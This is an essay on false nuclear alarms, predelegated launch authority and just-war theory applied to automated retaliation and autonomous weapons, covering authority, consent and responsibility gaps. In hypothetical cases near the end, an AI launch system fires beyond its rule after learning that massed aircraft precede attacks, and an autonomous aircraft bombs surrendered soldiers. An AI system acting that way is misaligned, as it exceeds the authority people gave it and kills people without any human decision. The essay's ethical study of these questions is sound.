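In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). Under a programme called RYAN, its officers abroad received lists of warning signs to look for, such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was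 coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took their reports as confirmation of its fears.

The sensors in this case were people, and they shared a fault. The same instructions had produced all their reports, so a hundred reports from a dozen capitals were not independent evidence, though they looked like it. The KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Such a score can look objective even when it depends on what frightened people chose to count.

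American assessments disagreed about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. An intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, finding that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The documents in the Archive's collection suggest that senior officials feared a first strike "to varying degrees", which seems the safest conclusion. Petrov's alarm came in the middle of this period, and an officer who shared Andropov's expectations would have had more reason to believe it.

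### Only the survivors can be studied

None of these false alarms led to nuclear war. If a duty officer had made the wrong call in 1979, there might be no historians left to write about it. The record would therefore consist of successes whether people were very good at catching false alarms or merely lucky.

Even without that problem, the sample is small. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, one more than the senators did, and people reached the right answer in all five. A system that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting five in a row right.

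Before June 1980 NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Brown promised Carter that he would be "brutally honest internally" but wanted to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. According to the Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed a chip or a tape to avoid admitting that the organisation had failed. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. Sagan also points out that the same errors could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

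Conventional warfare provides examples of some of the failures missing from the nuclear record, because people survive to investigate them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

### Evidence, time and the option of doing nothing

The NORAD cases are mainly evidence for the value of good sensors. Officers caught those errors because they could compare the raw data with the computer's conclusion, and software could have done much of that comparison. People added the most when something was wrong in a way nobody had planned for, such as missiles that had landed without exploding. But Petrov and the officers of B-59 had little independent evidence, and a mixture of judgement and luck saved them.

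Officers also need time to look for that evidence. Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines before it knew whether an attack was real, because it could switch them off again. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom urged Brzezinski to extend this principle to the whole arsenal, so that the president could ride out a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", rather than having to decide in the few minutes of warning NORAD could give.

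Launch under attack, an option to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, gives up that time. The Defense Department defended it as a way to strengthen deterrence. According to documents described by the National Security Archive (2019), a critique from within the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that policy should never require it. Blair believed that after the option entered the war plans in the late 1970s, it weakened older safeguards, because they had required confirmation that an attack was under way.

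In all these cases somebody had to act before a nuclear weapon could be used, so hesitation was safe. The duty officer in October 1979 prevented an escalation by not making a call. If launch were automatic, an officer would have to recognise the error and intervene in time. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off on 3 June because nobody stopped the procedure after the reason for it had disappeared.

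An officer may be formally free to call an alarm false and still be afraid to do it. Petrov believed that the investigators who questioned him wanted a scapegoat for the satellites' flaws. Officers who see a colleague treated that way learn to report whatever the computer shows.

The same freedom can lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. Brown worried in June 1980 that repeated false alarms would do this, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers would have recognised a real attack that arrived just after the faulty data. This is a serious objection for a country that must launch quickly or lose its weapons. For a country with submarines safely at sea, launching on a false warning is a much worse mistake than dismissing a real one, because the country can still retaliate after an attack but cannot recall missiles it has launched.

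## What does just-war theory require of whoever decides on war?

A country that can still retaliate after an attack needs somebody entitled to decide whether it should. Just-war theory, the long tradition of argument about when war can be right, sets a condition on who may decide. It separates *jus ad bellum*, justice in going to war, from *jus in bello*, justice in fighting it. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *Ethics of War Pt II*, explain the difference using the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between an adjective, whether a war is just, and an adverb, whether soldiers fight justly.

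Most lists of the conditions for going to war include a just cause, a right intention, last resort, harm in proportion to the good at stake, and legitimate authority. Legitimate authority means that someone entitled to decide for the political community has chosen to go to war. Writers also call it proper, right, competent or sovereign authority, according to *Just war and the question of authority*.

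Nuclear retaliation could fall under just-war theory's rules for going to war or its rules for fighting one. If Soviet missiles had already hit American cities, the two countries would have been at war, and a commander who retaliated would have been fighting that war. But until 1968 Furtherance called for a strike on China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked, which would have started a second war. Answering a conventional assault with nuclear weapons is also close to a new decision to go to war, because it changes what both sides stand to lose. The commanders who held these powers could therefore have decided on war as well as fought it.

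### Aquinas, Vitoria and Grotius

Thomas Aquinas put authority first among his conditions for a just war, in a thirteenth-century discussion reproduced in New Advent's *Question 40. War*. He argued that a private person may not call the people together to fight, because he can take his grievance to a superior's court. Rulers have the care of the community and may defend it against foreign enemies as they do against criminals. A private person who fights on a ruler's authority does no wrong, Aquinas added, because he uses the sword "as commissioned by another". The theory therefore allowed some delegation from early on.

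*The Second Relectio*, a sixteenth-century lecture by the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria on Spain's wars in the Americas, distinguishes self-defence from avenging a wrong, a distinction that matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. Anyone may fight in self-defence without permission, but normally only while the danger lasts. Only a state or its prince may avenge the wrong afterwards. The prince can't simply trust his own belief that his cause is just, since princes nearly always believe that. He must examine the causes very carefully and listen to opponents of the war. Vitoria concluded that war "ought not to be made on the sole judgment of the king", or of a few people, but on that of many wise and upright men.

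An American president with sole authority and less than ten minutes to decide could hardly meet the standard set by Vitoria's rule. For any strike beyond immediate defence, the normal launch procedure would violate that rule even if no one had delegated any authority.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius dealt directly with delegation a century later, in *The Division of War Into Public and Private*. He argued that only the sovereign should begin a war, because war endangers the whole state. But a sovereign with a large empire may give subordinates the power to start military operations if an enemy attacks or threatens them. Such a war still begins on the sovereign's authority, because a person is the author of whatever he empowers someone else to do.

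Grotius thought that a subordinate without such a commission could not rely on a guess about what the sovereign would want. By this test, a commander's authority comes from the president's approval of the instructions, and Feaver and Geers's appeal to what the president would presumably have ordered adds nothing to that authority.

Grotius was also strict about the limits of a commission. In his view, Julius Caesar could drive German forces out of Gaul, the province assigned to him, but should have consulted the Roman people before pursuing them into their own country. James Lay raised nearly the same objection to letting commanders abroad strike inside the Soviet bloc.

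More alarmingly, Grotius allowed a subordinate to act without a commission in an emergency that left no time to ask for one. His example was Lucius Pinarius, the Roman governor of Enna in Sicily, who learned that the inhabitants were plotting to defect to Carthage, killed them all and saved the garrison. General LeMay could have used the same reasoning to defend his plan to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off.

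### Why should it matter who decides?

These writers had several reasons for caring who decides, and the reasons don't all rule out the same kinds of delegation.

Just-war theory requires legitimate authority partly because war commits a whole community. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper on power and AI, gives a modern version of this reason: people are not governing themselves if those who hold power over them have no authority to use it. An officer with a valid commission can meet this demand. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel described the sovereign as the author of war, officers as his instruments, and weapons as lower instruments. Software that works out whether an ambiguous event falls under the president's rule is no longer just a weapon, because an officer who does this is exercising a public office. A cannon needs no authority of its own because it doesn't have to make that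 judgment.

Vitoria's main concern, public deliberation, gives less reason to distinguish an officer from a machine. Neither a lone general in a crisis nor a computer can hold a debate, so the debate has to happen when leaders write the rule. A legislature could in principle debate a launch program more thoroughly than anyone debated Furtherance. Under either arrangement, no one can object to the particular war once its facts are known, unless the officer thinks of an objection.

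The need for someone to answer for the decision favours giving it to an officer rather than a machine. Grotius wrote that the Romans had a right to punish Caesar for exceeding his commission, and that Cneus Manlius's own lieutenants accused him of attacking the Galatians without authority. Nobody can hold a machine to account in this way, though they may be able to hold the people who built or deployed it responsible. After a strike that kills the national leadership, the officer might also be the only person in the chain of command still alive to answer.

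The power to make peace may be the hardest requirement for a machine to meet, though it gets less attention. Grotius listed making war and making peace together among the powers of a sovereign. An attacker who wants to stop needs to reach somebody who can accept a ceasefire and make the forces keep to it. An officer with predelegated authority can stop shooting and perhaps agree to a local truce, but can't settle the terms of peace, and a program can stop only under conditions that somebody foresaw.

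### The revisionist challenge

In *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, Parry (2017) distinguishes two claims in the authority condition. The restrictive claim is that a war is unjust unless the right kind of body wages it. The permissive claim is that people who fight for such a body may do things that would otherwise be wrong, such as killing enemy soldiers in an unjust war.

The revisionist philosophers Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe reject both claims. They hold that the same moral rules govern war and private life. In private life, killing someone without consent has two main justifications. The person may be liable to defensive force because he or she is unjustly threatening someone, or the killing may be the lesser evil, needed to prevent much greater harm to others. On this view, a just war is a large number of killings that each meet one of these tests.

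Neither test depends on who does the killing. If a stranger doesn't need government permission to shoot a would-be murderer and save the victim, a group of strangers doesn't need it to fight a just war. Fabre extends this right to individuals. By the same reasoning, a government can't make a wrongful killing right by authorising it.

On the revisionist view, a strike that would be just if a president ordered it does not become unjust merely because a computer launched it. Revisionists can still object that the computer is bad at identifying who is liable, or that the strike is unlikely to succeed, but these are objections to its performance. Nor does a president's approval excuse those who carry out an unjust strike. If a commander had bombed China after a Soviet accident, Johnson's approval of the orders would have been no defence. Vitoria agreed that a subject convinced that a war is unjust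 may not serve in it, even at his prince's command, and automating the launch removes the person who might refuse.

The revisionists are persuasive about what makes a strike just. But someone still has to judge whether the facts justify one, often quickly and with poor evidence, and a community has good reason to care who that is.

### Consent and service

Parry accepts much of the revisionist view and looks for a role for authority within it. In one example, Angela attacks Vicky, and Vicky, who is competent to decide, refuses Rachel's help. It seems wrong for Rachel to defend Vicky anyway, even though Angela is liable to force. Perhaps a state likewise needs the consent of the people it fights for.

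It's hard to decide whose consent should count. A majority of a country's citizens might include the people committing the crimes that an intervention is meant to stop. Counting only the victims leaves out bystanders who may face stray bombs or an influx of refugees. Even among victims, majority rule gives odd results. Parry imagines ten hostages being tortured. Eight are committed to nonviolence and refuse rescue, but two want it, and Parry thinks a rescuer may go ahead. But if two are enough, one probably is too, and the consent condition would almost never stop a war.

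Parry answers that most wars differ from a hostage rescue in three ways. They often defend things a people holds collectively, such as political independence. They put the people they are meant to help at risk, and they harm bystanders for those people's sake. The last two differences are unusually large in nuclear retaliation, which could bring further attacks on the survivors and kill millions of people who had threatened nobody. Consent should therefore matter for nuclear retaliation if it matters for any war.

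Furtherance did badly by this standard, since Americans could not approve or reject orders they had never heard of. A public that openly debated an automatic system and voted for it would have given much better consent. But people who supported retaliation in peacetime might oppose it after an attack, when they had survived and wanted no more missiles. An officer might take that change into account, but a machine would need some way to receive that information.

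Parry defends the permissive claim with the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. On this "service" view, one person has authority over another in some area if the second person follows his or her own good reasons better by obeying than by judging alone. Suppose a soldier would judge rightly in 80 cases out of 100, and a commander in 95. The soldier should generally obey, although five of the 100 orders will be wrong. Some of those five may still bind the soldier, because finding the mistakes would mean redoing all the commander's reasoning.

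Clear mistakes, such as an order that contradicts the known facts, are an exception. A soldier who can spot two of the five bad orders this way, refuses those and obeys the rest is right 97 times out of 100.

The service view doesn't require the better judge to be human, though Parry doesn't discuss machines. A sufficiently reliable system could in principle have authority over a soldier in some part of war. The case is stronger for a machine that gives orders to people than for one that acts alone, because with nobody to refuse a clear mistake, the score falls back to 95. Authority over a soldier also wouldn't entitle the machine to start a war on a community's behalf. Parry thinks even many generally legitimate states fail this test for war as a whole.

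### Can an autonomous weapon have proper authority?

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) considers a best-case scenario for autonomous weapons. A state sets up a system in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups. The system detects a real and imminent attack, determines that diplomacy can't prevent it, and sends machines that capture or kill only the right people. The government may hear about it too late to respond. Phillips argues that this war lacked proper authority because the government never considered the conflict, so its will was absent.

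One could reply that the state authorised the system in advance. Phillips answers that advocates such as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh want machines to enforce the law impartially, in the name of justice, rather than carry out a nation's political will. That argument works against MacIntosh, but a government that builds such a system to protect its own citizens could still appeal to Grotius's rule about commissions.

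Phillips also uses two tests from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, which work better. Both the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is meant to benefit should be able to veto it. For example, if Kuwaitis had objected to the Gulf War of 1991, that would have been good evidence that the war was unjust. Neither group can veto a conflict that a machine starts and finishes before anyone hears of it.

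But speed and secrecy cause this problem, and a war can have both without any autonomous weapons. The American public couldn't veto Furtherance either. Phillips also assumes that people couldn't change the system's course because it is autonomous, but engineers can build in an off switch. Benbaji's third test, which Phillips leaves aside, concerns those who bear a war's burdens and is the most relevant to nuclear weapons. West Germans would have had no veto under the American instructions, which involved no software.

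Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, note that traditional theory treats the authority condition as unrelated to the choice of weapon. A lawful authority must start the war, whatever its forces then use to fight. This is right for a drone that a government sends into an existing war, but it doesn't fit Phillips's system, which determines whether there will be a conflict.

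*Mesterséges intelligencia és legitim autoritás a modern hadviselésben* (Lóránt, 2025), a Hungarian study of the war in Ukraine, concludes that AI weakens legitimate authority without making the principle invalid. Lóránt argues that AI can be a tool for exercising authority but can't hold it, because it can't accept moral responsibility, and that leaders find it hard to answer for software they can't explain. The argument is reasonable, but the Ukrainian examples support only part of it. They include drones that attack targets a pilot has locked onto and a gun turret that needs a person's approval to fire. These examples show how software changes the way a war already under way is fought, but they are weak evidence about who may start one.

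Steele and Heinze raise the problem of intention in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*. A machine can pursue a goal, but people supplied that goal, so it makes little sense to ask whether the machine fights for the right reasons. The leader who wrote the rule had intentions, but they may fit the eventual war badly.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues more broadly that government authority must be traceable to a human decision-maker, and that a chain of authorisation ending in an algorithm doesn't lead to one. This alone doesn't rule out automatic retaliation, because investigators could trace the launch to the leader who approved the rule. But the paper also makes the stronger claim that some decisions form a "Non-Delegable Core", in which a person must be present in the act of deciding, however good the software is. Perimeter's officers would have met this requirement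 if they were really free to refuse, but the fully automatic system that Oleg Belyakov wanted would not have.

AI is more likely to enter these decisions as an adviser, a prospect Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce in *Computer says, “war”*, part of a collection on AI and the decision to go to war. In *AI Optimized Violence and the Suffocation of Moral and Political Wisdom*, Renic (2025) considers optimism about AI misplaced even for the two conditions that seem to suit software best, a reasonable prospect of success and the risk of escalation. They seem to suit it because both call for estimates of probability.

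### A strike after the leaders are dead

Suppose an attack has killed a country's leaders, who had already authorized a commander or a computer to retaliate. The leaders were able to judge some of the just-war conditions when they gave that authorization, but much of what matters would become clear only later.

| Condition | What leaders can judge beforehand | What depends on the event |
|---|---|---|
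| Just cause | What kinds of attack would justify a reply | Who attacked, and whether it was an accident |
| Legitimate authority | Who receives permission, and on what terms | Whether a successor is alive and can be reached |
| Proportionality | Rough estimates of the deaths a strike would cause | The size of the attack, and what a strike could still prevent |
| Last resort | Very little | Whether the attacker has stopped or wants to negotiate |

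A person on the spot may not know these things either. A computer could have received the same signals as Perimeter's officers, but the officers could treat missing information as a reason to wait, even if nobody had told them to.

Proportionality is the requirement that changes most between when the rule is written and when the strike happens. Phillips adopts the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that every relevant harm counts against a war, but only certain goods, mainly those tied to its just cause, count in its favour. Before an attack, leaders can count deterring the war they hope to prevent as a good. After it, deterrence has failed, and the main good left is stopping further attacks. A strike on the scale of the first unified American war plan could be the lesser evil only if it prevented even greater harm, but an enemy that had already fired most of its missiles would have few left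 to destroy.

Vitoria distinguished defence, which needs no special authority, from punishment, which requires the authority of a state. Shooting down an approaching bomber is defence while the danger lasts, and destroying missiles that are about to be fired can be defence too. Once the danger has passed, only punishment remains. Vitoria held that even a state may never intentionally kill innocent people, which rules out destroying a city in revenge, whoever orders it. The distinction between defence and punishment is a better reason than speed for delegating air defence more readily than retaliation. The authority condition by itself therefore gives little reason to forbid an automatic air-defence system, though such a system could still hit the wrong aircraft.

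It's less clear whether the dead leaders' permission still counts. Grotius thought that a sovereign or his successor could cancel the sovereign's acts, and that sovereign power returned to the nation if the ruling family died out. By this reasoning, a president's successors or the surviving public could withdraw the permission, but predelegation takes effect when nobody can reach them. A commander can hold fire while still trying to reach them, whereas an automatic system might leave nobody able to stop the next missile.

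### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In a 1977 passage that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war". The theory depends on soldiers being able to aim at other soldiers and spare civilians, which they cannot do with a weapon that destroys a city. But even if carrying out a nuclear strike would be wrong, threatening it might prevent the war.

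Walzer thought that destroying cities would be deeply wrong, and that threatening to destroy them was wrong too. He still accepted deterrence for the time being as a response to what he called a supreme emergency, a danger so grave that a community may break the usual rules to survive. In his view, leaders threaten evil so that they won't have to do it, and they have a duty to look for a better arrangement.

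In his 1978 article "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence", the American philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a leader who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, where the retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good. Retaliating would be wrong, and many people believe that it is also wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. But forming this intention might save millions of lives, and the leader would probably never have to act on it. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

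However, a rational and good leader would have trouble forming the intention to retaliate. The leader knows that after an attack there would be no good reason to retaliate, and so expects not to. Nobody can intend to do something they are sure they won't do. Kavka later illustrated this with a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mild poison the following afternoon. The money arrives before the afternoon, so the winner has no reason to drink. Anyone who sees this in advance can't form the intention. Kavka concluded that a good leader might be right to try to become a worse person who really would retaliate.

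A leader who automates retaliation needs only to switch on a machine today and doesn't have to intend to kill anyone later. But once the machine is on, the leader has already done everything needed for the killing to happen if deterrence fails. That weakens the moral case for automation, because much of the appeal of Kavka's argument comes from the possibility that a person who makes a threat will never carry it out, even if the threat fails. Walzer's tolerance of deterrence also depends on the difference between threatening and killing.

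Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, retaliation would kill another 100 million, and the machine cuts the chance of an attack from 0.3% a year to 0.1%. Compared with no retaliation, the machine prevents an average of 200,000 deaths a year and causes 100,000, because it still retaliates after the attacks it fails to deter. If a mistaken launch and the enemy's reply would kill 200 million people, the machine does more harm than good once the chance of such a mistake exceeds 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years.

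This calculation also favors the machine, because it treats a death the leader causes as no worse than one the leader fails to prevent. Vitoria would have rejected that, and so would revisionists, who allow the killing of innocent people only to prevent much greater harm. An officer who might refuse to retaliate lowers the expected deaths from retaliation, provided the enemy doesn't count on a refusal. If the officer would refuse half the time and the threat deterred just as well, retaliation would cause an average of 50,000 deaths a year instead of 100,000.

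In Kavka's example, the leader has to intend retaliation only because the enemy would somehow detect a bluff. A British prime minister can bluff quite easily by writing "hold fire" in the letters to the submarine commanders, which keeps the threat in place without any intention to kill. A leader could also secretly disconnect an automatic system, but the engineers who maintained it would probably find out.

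## Who answers for a decision that a machine makes?

In June 1980 a failing chip caused American bomber crews to start their engines, but nobody would blame the chip. Something can cause harm without being to blame for it. People are to blame only if they did wrong, which usually means they knew what they were doing and could have acted differently.

Legal liability is different again, because a court can sometimes make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) gives the example of a company selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. People can also be answerable, which means they must explain their reasons to those affected. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to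 know who was responsible and why.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The argument that AI weapons will create such gaps is mainly about blame and criminal punishment. Governments can more easily arrange beforehand who will pay compensation and who will have to explain what happened.

### How a gap could open

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, and so takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

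This no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The delay isn't simply a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

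Sparrow applies similar reasoning to war. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns and chooses for itself.
3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.
4. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
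5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias stops at the third step and concludes that law and morality have to adapt, because society can't do without learning machines. Sparrow defends the remaining steps with an imagined aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft makes no mistake about the facts, but it might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

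The programmers couldn't predict what the aircraft would learn, and they may have warned the buyers of this risk. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. But if it could suffer in the way that punishment requires, it would matter morally as much as a human soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nobody. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act independently but can't fully answer for what they do.

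Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible. The objection is to weapons that typically do so.

The second step of the argument doesn't fit every automatic weapon. The retaliation system that Oleg Belyakov wanted in 1985 would presumably have followed a fixed list of conditions, and whoever approved the list would have known what was supposed to set the system off. The people who built it and switched it on would have remained responsible for a launch. A gap in responsibility opens only if designers let the machine interpret its instructions more freely, as they would have to if it were to handle situations that the instructions didn't cover. Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the machine becomes more like the commander it replaces.

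### Accepting the risk

Simpson and Müller reply that the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for what it does, even if they can't control each action. They agree that responsibility gaps can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents couldn't have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to arm a person or a machine that isn't competent to use a weapon.

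Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it would be unfair to the officer, who might be punished for a machine's choice. That worry is reasonable for a junior officer who launches a drone that the army has approved, but much weaker for a president who gives software the power to start a nuclear war. The president could have refused to take the risk, even without being able to control the launch. Accepting even a small risk is harder to excuse when the possible outcome is worse.

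Simpson and Müller also argue that some gaps in responsibility are tolerable. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They would allow autonomous weapons on similar terms if the risk to civilians were lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allowed. Officials would be to blame if they set the standard too low, engineers if they failed to meet it, and commanders if they used the weapon outside its limits. A civilian might still die without anyone being at fault, but civilians as a group would be safer.

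This is a good argument for weapons that armies use often enough to count the mistakes, but nobody can do that for a nuclear launch system in real wars. Simpson and Müller also accept that some failures are too serious to permit, and a mistaken nuclear launch is an obvious candidate. They add that no engineer can make failure impossible, so the harm a system could do may outweigh anything it could achieve.

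### Would soldiers be easier to hold responsible?

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended, whereas real soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry, and they misjudge what they see. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than people do.

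Heller argues that a responsibility gap counts against machines only if it is larger than the one that already exists with soldiers. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. So a soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly careless.

Critics also worry that so many people help to build and use an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller thinks that having so many people involved may make it easier to find someone responsible. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The military officer who switched it on may not have known about the weakness, but the programmer who tested it might have. If so, a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime.

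Replying to Heller's article in a symposium, the international lawyer Marta Bo argues that human and machine errors are too closely connected to compare. Programmers and the workers who label training data shape what a targeting system recognises, and the system's suggestions shape what its operators decide. Armies also lack good figures on how often people make targeting errors, so there is no reliable baseline for judging the machine.

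Bo doesn't think the existing gap is inevitable either. It exists partly because the law focuses on intended harm and partly because governments have lacked the will to investigate unintended harm. As people move from choosing targets to supervising machines, Bo expects prosecutions to depend more on whether they failed to intervene and whether they could have foreseen the danger. There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

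Heller's comparison fairly answers the claim that only machines leave deaths unpunished, but it doesn't show that the gap in accountability is acceptable. Bo is right to resist using one failure of accountability to excuse another.

### Command responsibility

Commanders often lose their jobs over things they didn't do. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship is in a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway because she is responsible for the ship.

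Criminal law asks for more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if three conditions hold:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
- the commander knew about it or should have known;
- the commander failed to prevent or punish it.

Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, get more protection. They can be held responsible only if they knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it.

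Each condition is hard to apply when the subordinate is software. On the usual view, software can't intend anything, so it can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent. A commander may not understand the software well enough to know what it will do, a problem that Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on unlawful executions, raised in a 2013 report for the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* points out that a commander can't punish a robot.

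Heller replies that the rule still covers the people who program and operate the weapon. Prosecutors may not need to identify the culprit. In the Naser Orić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a special gap in command responsibility only when nobody can identify the culprit and the culprit's group is outside any chain of command, military or civilian.

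A commander can be held responsible in this way only if a person committed a crime. If the programmers, operators and commander all acted reasonably and the machine still did something terrible, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Victims might sue, but Human Rights Watch notes that American defence contractors are generally immune from claims over weapon design, and many victims would lack the money or access to a court.

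Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, recording every lethal operation and reviewing it afterwards, dividing responsibility among the people involved, and relying more on the responsibility of states. These measures would help to settle who pays compensation and who has to explain what happened, but they couldn't make someone blameworthy who had done nothing wrong.

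### The dignity of those killed

Heyns also objected that letting a machine decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if lawyers closed every gap and autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If so, no benefit could justify it. He believed that a person should deliberate over the use of lethal force and accept responsibility for each death it causes.

The report compares this with the reluctance of legal systems to try people in their absence. It also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to kill, and that every death without one is arbitrary. Human Rights Watch objects that these weapons reduce people to data points. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because it makes killing more routine.

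Heller thinks this objection treats machines too much like people. In Heller's view, the people who write an autonomous weapon's rules make the decision to kill, and the weapon only carries out those rules. Heller also accuses critics of these weapons of imagining an old-fashioned war in which soldiers mostly kill face to face. Filler notes that other critics of the objection would accept some indignity if machines killed fewer people and did it less cruelly.

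Heller's answer is only partly convincing, because Heyns is concerned with the decision to kill a particular person, which differs from deciding which kinds of people a weapon may attack. But a general who orders a nuclear strike doesn't consider each victim either. Sparrow similarly argues that weapons of mass destruction are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. The dignity argument is therefore a strong objection to nuclear attacks on cities, but a weaker reason to prefer that a general rather than a machine order them.

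Heyns's point about mercy applies better to nuclear weapons. Soldiers can behave worse than the law requires, but some also refuse to kill when the law would allow it. A retaliation rule might permit a strike that an officer would refuse to order.

### Two wrongful launches

Under a simplified version of Eisenhower's 1959 instructions, a commander is to retaliate if there has been a nuclear attack on the United States and nobody can reach the president. In one hypothetical case, an American bomb explodes by accident at an airbase and cuts the lines to Washington. The commander mistakes the explosion for a Soviet attack and sends bombers against Soviet military bases. In a second case, decades later, an AI system with the same authority under the same rule classifies a similar accident as an attack and launches missiles at similar targets.

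| | Commander in 1959 | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | The president, with advisers | The president, with advisers, and the engineers who turned the rule into software |
| Who judged the facts? | The commander | The software, using sensors and tests that people chose |
| Who could have refused? | The commander, and then the bomber crews | The people who approved the system or switched it on, and any crews still needed for the launch |
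| Who could explain the judgement? | The commander | Engineers, if the records survived |
| Who could be tried? | The commander, and perhaps the president | The president, and perhaps those who built, tested or approved the system |

The president's position hardly changes, because in both cases the president approved a rule that could start a war by mistake and has to answer for that.

The machine also makes less difference to a trial than one might expect. If the commander honestly believed that the attack had happened, a court might struggle to convict him, for the reason Heller gives about the ambulance. Prosecutors might have a stronger case against the people behind the AI system, because they had months or years to test it, while the commander had only minutes to decide under terrible pressure. If the tests had shown that the software sometimes mistook accidents for attacks, approving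 it would have been reckless.

Under predelegation, investigators could ask the commander what he believed, what he doubted and why he didn't wait. If an AI makes the decision, there is no such person to question. Software might leave a more complete record of its inputs, and Filler points out that such records can help to hold people to account. But a record of how a system reached its output provides only what Filler calls traceability, and somebody still has to answer for the result.

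The automated system also removes a chance for someone to refuse after the explosion. Everyone who approved it could have objected only to the general rule, before anyone knew about the accident. The absence of bomber crews who could refuse comes from the design of the forces rather than from AI, since Perimeter also bypassed the missile crews.

The difference is greater if the launch breaks the rule. If the commander attacks because he sees Soviet aircraft massing, as General LeMay said he would, he has disobeyed, and the president can dismiss him and have him tried. If the AI system launches because it has learned that massed aircraft often come before an attack, no person has disobeyed. The engineers may not be to blame if they tested the system carefully and had no sign that it would do this. The only person left to blame may then be whoever gave such a system the authority to launch.

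Trials matter less if a nuclear war has destroyed the courts or killed the people who should appear in them. It would therefore be useful to establish, before any launch, who approved the system, what they knew about its faults and what they must explain to the public.

### When leaders hide behind the machine

Filler's main concern is that leaders will use machines to avoid feeling responsible for decisions that are still theirs. A system might give a target a high confidence score after checking the expected civilian deaths. The leader who approves the strike can then think of it as technically authorised instead of as a personal choice to kill. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". If the strike goes wrong, senior leaders can say they didn't know enough about the system, and the blame falls on the people below them.

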